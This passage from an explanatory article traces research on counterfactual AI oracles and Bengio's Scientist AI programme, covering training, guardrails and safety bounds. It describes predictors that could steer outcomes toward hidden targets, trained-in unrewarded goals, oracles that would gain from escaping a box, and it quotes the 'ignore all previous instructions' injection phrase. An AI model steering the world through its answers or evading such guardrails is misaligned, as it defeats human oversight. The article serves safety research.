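| 2018 | 11 | 4 |
| 2019 | 11 | 11 |
| 2020 | 3 | 2 |
| 2021 | 2 | 2 |
| 2022 | 9 | 9 |
| 2023 | 6 | 6 |
| 2024 | 3 | 3 |
| 2025 | 7 | 7 |

Interest rose sharply in 2019 and dropped just as sharply the next year. Armstrong wrote seven of the eleven posts from 2019, and his last one under the tag announced the contest results in June 2020. Much of the apparent collapse is therefore due to one researcher moving on. He later co-founded a start-up, Aligned AI. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where he had worked with Bostrom and Sandberg, closed in April 2024. That was nearly four years after his last tagged post, too late to have caused the drop, but the closure may have made a revival less likely.

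The recovery in 2022 came from people writing about language models. Four of that year's nine posts, including *Simulators*, which has the highest score of any post under the tag, treat a model trained on text as a predictor that users can steer with prompts. Writers had begun to use different terms, so the tag probably misses some later work. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, posted on the forum as a series in 2023, isn't under it. The seven posts from 2025 are weak evidence of another recovery, because one person wrote three of them and none had scored above 9 points by early 2026. Armstrong's contest announcement, by comparison, had 59 points and 154 comments.

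The decline is clearer for the counterfactual oracle. After 2019 only one post under the tag mentions the design in its title. It asked in February 2023 about the risk of asking an oracle something whose answer had already been erased, and nobody replied. Links to Dai's post show a similar pattern. Of the 20 posts and comments that link to it, 12 date from 2019 and 2020, two from 2021, four from 2022 and one from 2023, with nothing more until a comment in February 2026. The links from 2022 and 2023 come mostly from work on language models and other predictors, where the idea was still used as background. Forum links are a poor substitute for counting academic citations, and they don't capture the research on performative prediction, which was growing over the same years.

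Hardly anyone explained why they had stopped. Byrnes's note gives no reason. Gwern writes that oracle AIs "remain mostly hypothetical because it's unclear how to write such utility functions" (formulas for what a system values). This isn't quite right for the counterfactual oracle, because Armstrong's formula for its reward fits on one line. The unsolved problem was how to train a network to pursue only that reward.

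The clearest personal account comes from a commenter under Byrnes's post, who wrote "as somebody who originally really wanted this to work out" but came to think that an oracle was "not a concept that really coheres beyond the level of verbal arguments". In their experience, the arguments failed once one tried to work out the algorithms or the physics. A machine that may only change the pixels on a screen must also change the voltages in its own circuits and the brain of whoever is looking at the screen, and no rule about pixels specifies where its permitted effects end.

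## Scientist AI and the return of counterfactual questions, 2024 to 2026

The Scientist AI programme limits an oracle's effects through its training. The system can predict what its answers will cause, but training doesn't reward or penalise it for causing anything.

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who won the 2018 Turing Award, leads the programme at LawZero, a non-profit he launched in Montreal in June 2025. LawZero's initial funding was $40 million according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* and $30 million according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. A few months before the launch, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presented the design, a question-answering system that builds theories to explain its data and only computes the probabilities of answers.

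*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence. A boxed oracle has few affordances, but boxing it does not change its goals. Scientist AI is supposed to be as intelligent as possible, with few affordances and no goals.

The programme's formal safety argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, borrows an idea from earlier oracle research, which is to disconnect a system from the effects of its answers. Bengio and his co-authors say that this research tried to contain a finished superintelligence, whereas they want to "train the AI within the box", so that it is unlikely to develop preferences at all. This describes Armstrong's work fairly, since he deliberately assumed an oracle that would gain from escaping,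 but it fits Christiano and Dai less well, because they had already treated the counterfactual oracle as a way to train a system.

### Facts and claims

Bengio and colleagues worry that a language model trained to imitate human text will also pick up the drives behind it, such as the desire to persuade, please or deceive. They would therefore convert the text before training, a step they call contextualization. They would enter direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems as facts, and nearly everything else as a record that somebody said something, with the speaker, place and date. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes this as teaching the system to distinguish "someone claimed X is true" from "X is true".

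A web page that says the Earth is flat is thus recorded as a true statement that the page makes this claim. If the internet filled up with such pages, an ordinary model would become more likely to repeat the claim, while the predictor would only learn more about the people who wrote it. The same step might weaken a common attack on chatbots, in which someone writes an instruction to ignore all previous instructions. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* says the system would take in that instruction as a record that somebody wrote those words.

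For each claim, the system must also estimate the probability that the claim is true. It aims for the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that remains after updating an initial estimate on all the evidence. Suppose the manufacturer with the loan has a 70% chance of being able to pay its debts. Companies that can pay say so 95% of the time, and companies that can't pay claim that they can 80% of the time. Once the chief executive says the company can pay, the probability becomes

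0.7 × 0.95 / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.73

The statement is worth very little, because almost any company would make it. An imitator would learn to repeat it.

The predictor's target is the probability of *y* in context *x*, P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n), where P_0 is the prior, or initial estimate, and D_n is the training data. The prior favours theories with short descriptions. This posterior takes every possible theory into account, so nobody can compute it exactly, and a network learns to approximate it. A second network proposes explanations for the predictor to evaluate. Fornasiere and colleagues allow this second network to produce misleading arguments because the predictor checks them.

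The weak point is that the network may learn the wrong meaning of "true". Its estimate of whether the company can pay could easily become an estimate of what a trustworthy source would say about it. Bengio and colleagues expect the network to favor facts because a single fact can explain many claims by different people. They call this an assumption and suggest testing it by rephrasing and translating questions to see whether the answers change. They have listed requirements for the software that would sort facts from claims, but they haven't produced it.

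Researchers call the broader problem "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), which means getting a model to report what it has worked out internally instead of what people would say. According to the summary of a talk by Bengio in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. This claim depends on the assumption about facts.

### Training that ignores consequences

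Consequence-invariant training, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, must not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what its deployed predictions cause, or because of what anyone expects or wants them to cause.

The rule excludes more than reinforcement learning. Suppose a company saves 20 versions of a predictor, tries each with customers and keeps the one with the most accurate forecasts. Like the random testing in Demski's parable, this selection would favour versions that steer. Under the rule, the company can only choose the version that best fits a fixed set of data. The population-based training that taught Krueger's small systems to steer would also break the rule. LawZero compares a predictor that steers to a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then plays badly.

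The rule covers one training run at a time. The next predictor can learn from the observed effects of released answers, so forecasts could still drift towards a self-consistent answer over several generations of models, as they can with language models. Careful records would help. For example, if the data include the forecast an oracle published before a company reported its profit, the next predictor can learn how the forecast affected the profit.

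Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. If possible futures that the prior treats as equally likely are swapped, training must treat predictors the same way as before. In one example, a marker moves left or right along a number line, and its chance of moving right is whatever the predictor announces, within limits of 1/4 and 3/4. Any announcement in that range is accurate, so a predictor with a secret target could steer the marker towards it.

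The left-right symmetry rules out some hidden targets but not others. A predictor that respects it can't steer the marker to +5 from both sides, because if it pushes the marker right at +3, it must push it left just as hard at −3, away from +5. But it could still hold the marker near 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues require only the training process to respect the symmetry, because an imperfect predictor will make lopsided mistakes. They add that this is hard to test from outside.

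### "If you were to output q"

Heitzig traces the programme's counterfactual questions to a 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues. Fornasiere and colleagues, who state the training question most plainly, want to ask the predictor "what would be the probability of event Y if you were to output q" for many values of *q*.

Armstrong's oracle answers one counterfactual question, about the world in which nobody reads its answer, while this version covers every answer people might read. For the manufacturer, the correct response is 30% when *q* is 30% and 90% when *q* is 90%. In the toy economy, where the question would be about expected profit, the correct response is 7.8 when *q* is 6 and 10.5 when *q* is 10.5. Together the responses describe how the world reacts to forecasts. The predictor can't gain by choosing a convenient *q*, because *q* is part of the question.

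Bengio and colleagues treat the supposed output as an intervention, as though somebody had typed it in by hand. A good oracle's answer is also evidence, so anyone who learns that the answer was 90% will suspect that the company's accounts look terrible. But if a technician typed in 90% at random, the number is not evidence about the accounts, and the predictor only has to work out how readers will react. The supposed answer can therefore change the predictor's estimates of the future but not of the past.

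Fornasiere and colleagues admit that answering these questions accurately "remains an open problem". When an oracle publishes an answer, people see what follows but never what would have followed a different answer. Armstrong's erasures would supply real examples of the one counterfactual he needed, whereas this design needs reactions to every *q*, including forecasts that nobody has published. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the data, but it is hard to know how well lessons from a toy market would apply to a bank run.

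### A guardrail that can withhold answers

Separate code called the scaffold decides whether people see the predictor's answers, using the predictor as a guardrail. The designers first name an outcome they consider harmful. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the predictor to estimate the probability of that harm if it releases the answer and if it releases nothing. It converts each probability *p* to log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold.

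In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the scaffold withholds it. If the chance of harm were 1% without an answer, releasing the figure would raise the odds of harm from 1:99 to 3:7, a factor of about 42, or an increase of 3.7 in log-odds.

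The same check could protect the manufacturer. If the designers counted its bankruptcy as a harm, the guardrail would block the 90% forecast.

However, withholding an answer can also be dangerous. If an engineer asks whether a dam will hold, people could die without the answer, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need separate analysis. Small risks can also add up. If the effects add, a hundred answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.05 would turn a 1% risk into a 60% risk. The safety argument therefore assumes that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total risk acceptable.

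A guardrail could also check what other AI systems do. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The predictor would estimate the chance that the patch fixes the flaw, interrupts an essential service or opens a new security hole. They treat this as one layer of protection among several, alongside limits on the agent's permissions and independent monitoring.

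Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that users of a public version should be able to ask only about facts, not about what agents would do. Otherwise, somebody could ask what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug. This restriction would also exclude many of the best ideas from Armstrong's contest, because they involve asking what people would have written or decided.

### The chance of a dangerous predictor

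Training might still produce a predictor with a goal that nobody rewarded, which is the inner alignment problem. Bengio and colleagues don't claim to rule this out. They prove a limit on its probability:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with its guardrail on, deploying it would raise the log-odds of the named harm above an acceptable limit. The derivation of the bound sorts all possible predictors into bands with about the same training loss, or distance from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply a band's share of dangerous predictors.

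Suppose that before training, at most one predictor in a billion in each band is dangerous, and that training multiplies this share by at most 1,000. Then the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million, whichever band it ends up in.

That is essentially the whole proof, and it leaves open whether the two factors are that small. For R_shell, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot slowly damages the mental health of 100 people, and to allow this a guardrail would have to wrongly approve 100 critical messages to each of them. If each of these 10,000 mistakes were made by 1% of predictors, and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

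They point out that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that the figure is only an illustration. Independence is the hardest part to believe, because a network that has learned to underrate slow psychological harm would make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason, without any plan. They acknowledge in the technical appendix that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the errors that matter for harm barely affect the training loss.

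The argument for a small C_bad is that training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors. But if Hubinger was right in 2019 that training can produce long-term goals it never rewards, C_bad could be large. The theorem requires C_bad to be finite, which is a much weaker condition than being small.

Nobody can directly calculate either factor in practice. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't confirm it.

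The definition of danger also uses the posterior's estimate of harm rather than the true probability. If the data contain too little information about some hazard, a predictor could match the posterior and still miss the hazard. The bound doesn't cover deliberate misuse, harm from a single unintentional error, or interactions between several predictors. Such interactions were one of the main worries about counterfactual oracles in 2019.

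*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* criticises a bound that Bengio and colleagues published in 2025, focusing on two assumptions. One is "realizability", which means that the theories the system considers include a correct theory of the world. The 2026 argument still relies on this assumption. It is defended on the grounds that the system can express theories in ordinary language, mathematics and computer code of any length, so every known scientific theory should be among those it considers.

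### Choosing what to announce

The predictor's estimates don't determine which answer to publish. The scaffold looks for a self-consistent answer, which has to satisfy

q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q))

Here Q is the predictor's estimate, and "do" marks the answer as an intervention. For the manufacturer, both 30% and 90% pass. Bengio and colleagues want the scaffold to choose between such answers by explicit criteria that people have audited, such as the lowest predicted chance of harm. That criterion would select 30% if the designers counted bankruptcy as a harm. If no answer passes, the scaffold can choose one that comes close to passing.

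This puts somebody's values into the product, which the founder in Demski's parable wanted to avoid. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest picking the answer that commits to the least about the future, though they don't define this precisely.

Heitzig objects more generally to answers based on the assumption that nobody will read them. That assumption is "plainly false" once the user has read the answer. If the outcome depends on what she now believes, the answer doesn't describe her actual situation.

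The objection is strong when someone wants to know what will happen, but weaker when she is deciding whether to change something. An owner who asks whether her business will fail may want to know what happens if she carries on as before, and a counterfactual oracle comes close to answering that. The objection also applies more directly to Armstrong's oracle than to the training question from Fornasiere and colleagues, which is conditional on the oracle giving a particular answer. Heitzig himself notes that Bengio's 2026 paper, like his own, addresses what will happen once someone has read the answer.

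### The founder's three answers

For the start-up founder in Heitzig's example, the self-consistent answers are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. If the oracle says nothing, her chance of success is 0.4.

The three answers differ in stability. Announcing 0.4 discourages investors and lowers the chance to 0.31. Announcing 0.31 lowers it to 0.23, and further rounds lower it towards 0.1. An announcement slightly above 0.8 leads towards 0.9, and one slightly below 0.8 leads down to 0.1.

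Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, so that it doesn't have to pick one of the three. It wouldn't be enough to require only that announcing the set leads to a probability inside it. The set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 would both meet that requirement, so the oracle would again have to choose. The whole range from 0 to 1 would also meet it, but gives no information about the probability.

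He therefore adds a condition. A reader might narrow the set down and act on the smaller set, so the answer has to remain correct whichever part of it she uses. If *f*(C′) is the probability of success when people act on the set C′, the answer C must satisfy

C = { *f*(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

The oracle's answer is a set of probabilities. It must contain every probability that some way of narrowing the set would lead to, and no others. The Knaster–Tarski theorem, a result in order theory, guarantees that a smallest such set exists. The oracle reports that set, so it has no choice of answer.

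The set starts with 0.4, the probability when no answer is announced. Announcing 0.4 gives 0.31, which joins the set. So do 0.23, the result of announcing 0.31, and about 0.27, the result of announcing 0.4 and 0.31 together. (Heitzig assumes that people react to the middle of a range, and that a wide range pulls the outcome back towards 0.4.) Repeating these steps produces every probability from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus separate points up to 0.40. The set includes 0.1 but neither 0.8 nor 0.9, because the process starts at 0.4 and never rises above it.

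Heitzig also offers an even-handed version, the smallest such set that includes the no-answer figure and all three self-consistent answers. It runs from 0.10 to 0.90, which is too wide to help the founder much. Heitzig leaves open which version is better.

The choice between them matters a lot. Under his assumptions, announcing the smaller set would reduce her chance of success from 0.4 to about 0.22, while announcing the wider one would leave it at about 0.41. The oracle no longer decides her future, but whoever wrote the rule strongly influences it. Heitzig wanted to remove the system's discretion, and he succeeds because people can fix and inspect the rule before anyone asks a question.

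In the manufacturer example, his rule gives the same answer as Armstrong's oracle. With no answer, the chance of bankruptcy is 30%, and announcing 30% doesn't change it, so the smallest set contains only 30%. The same happens whenever the no-answer figure is self-consistent.

Heitzig suggests using his rule in the Scientist AI scaffold, where it could replace a criterion that people have to judge. The rule would need some changes because the scaffold releases a single answer. Like the training question, it would also need information about how people would react to unpublished answers, which Heitzig lists among his open questions.

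### Tests and outside criticism

As of December 2026, no one has published a large-scale demonstration of Scientist AI. The July paper contains no experiments, and LawZero presented it as a formal argument with proposed tests, not an absolute guarantee. Lu and Bengio describe design requirements, and in November Be Giant still described the system as under construction. Heitzig's start-up example is a calculation that uses an invented reaction curve.

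Bengio told The Guardian that he wants to demonstrate the method first and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. In the same remarks, which TRT World reported, he said a guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. The most expensive part would therefore remain after a successful small demonstration. The predictor also can't start from an existing language model, although Bengio and colleagues think experiments that start from one could provide useful evidence.

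*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the design would have the same kind of alignment failures as agents, and that the method falls short in theory and practice. It also questions whether an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. The 2026 version of the design partly avoids this problem because its predictor models the effects of its own released answers.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* mentions another published objection, that a system can't learn what causes what without acting. This seems too strong for most science, because people have run many experiments and the predictor can learn from the records. The objection is stronger when the system has to predict reactions to an oracle's answers, because few experiments have tested those.

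The podcast host Rob Wiblin says the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI used to be that the world wants agents and it isn't one. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said the system's foundation is a predictor trained without reinforcement learning, and he now believes developers can turn it into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The July paper leaves the safety of such agents to future work. Wiblin adds that critics doubt that the approach would be as technically solid in practice, and that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter because the leading models are advancing so quickly and cost so much to match.
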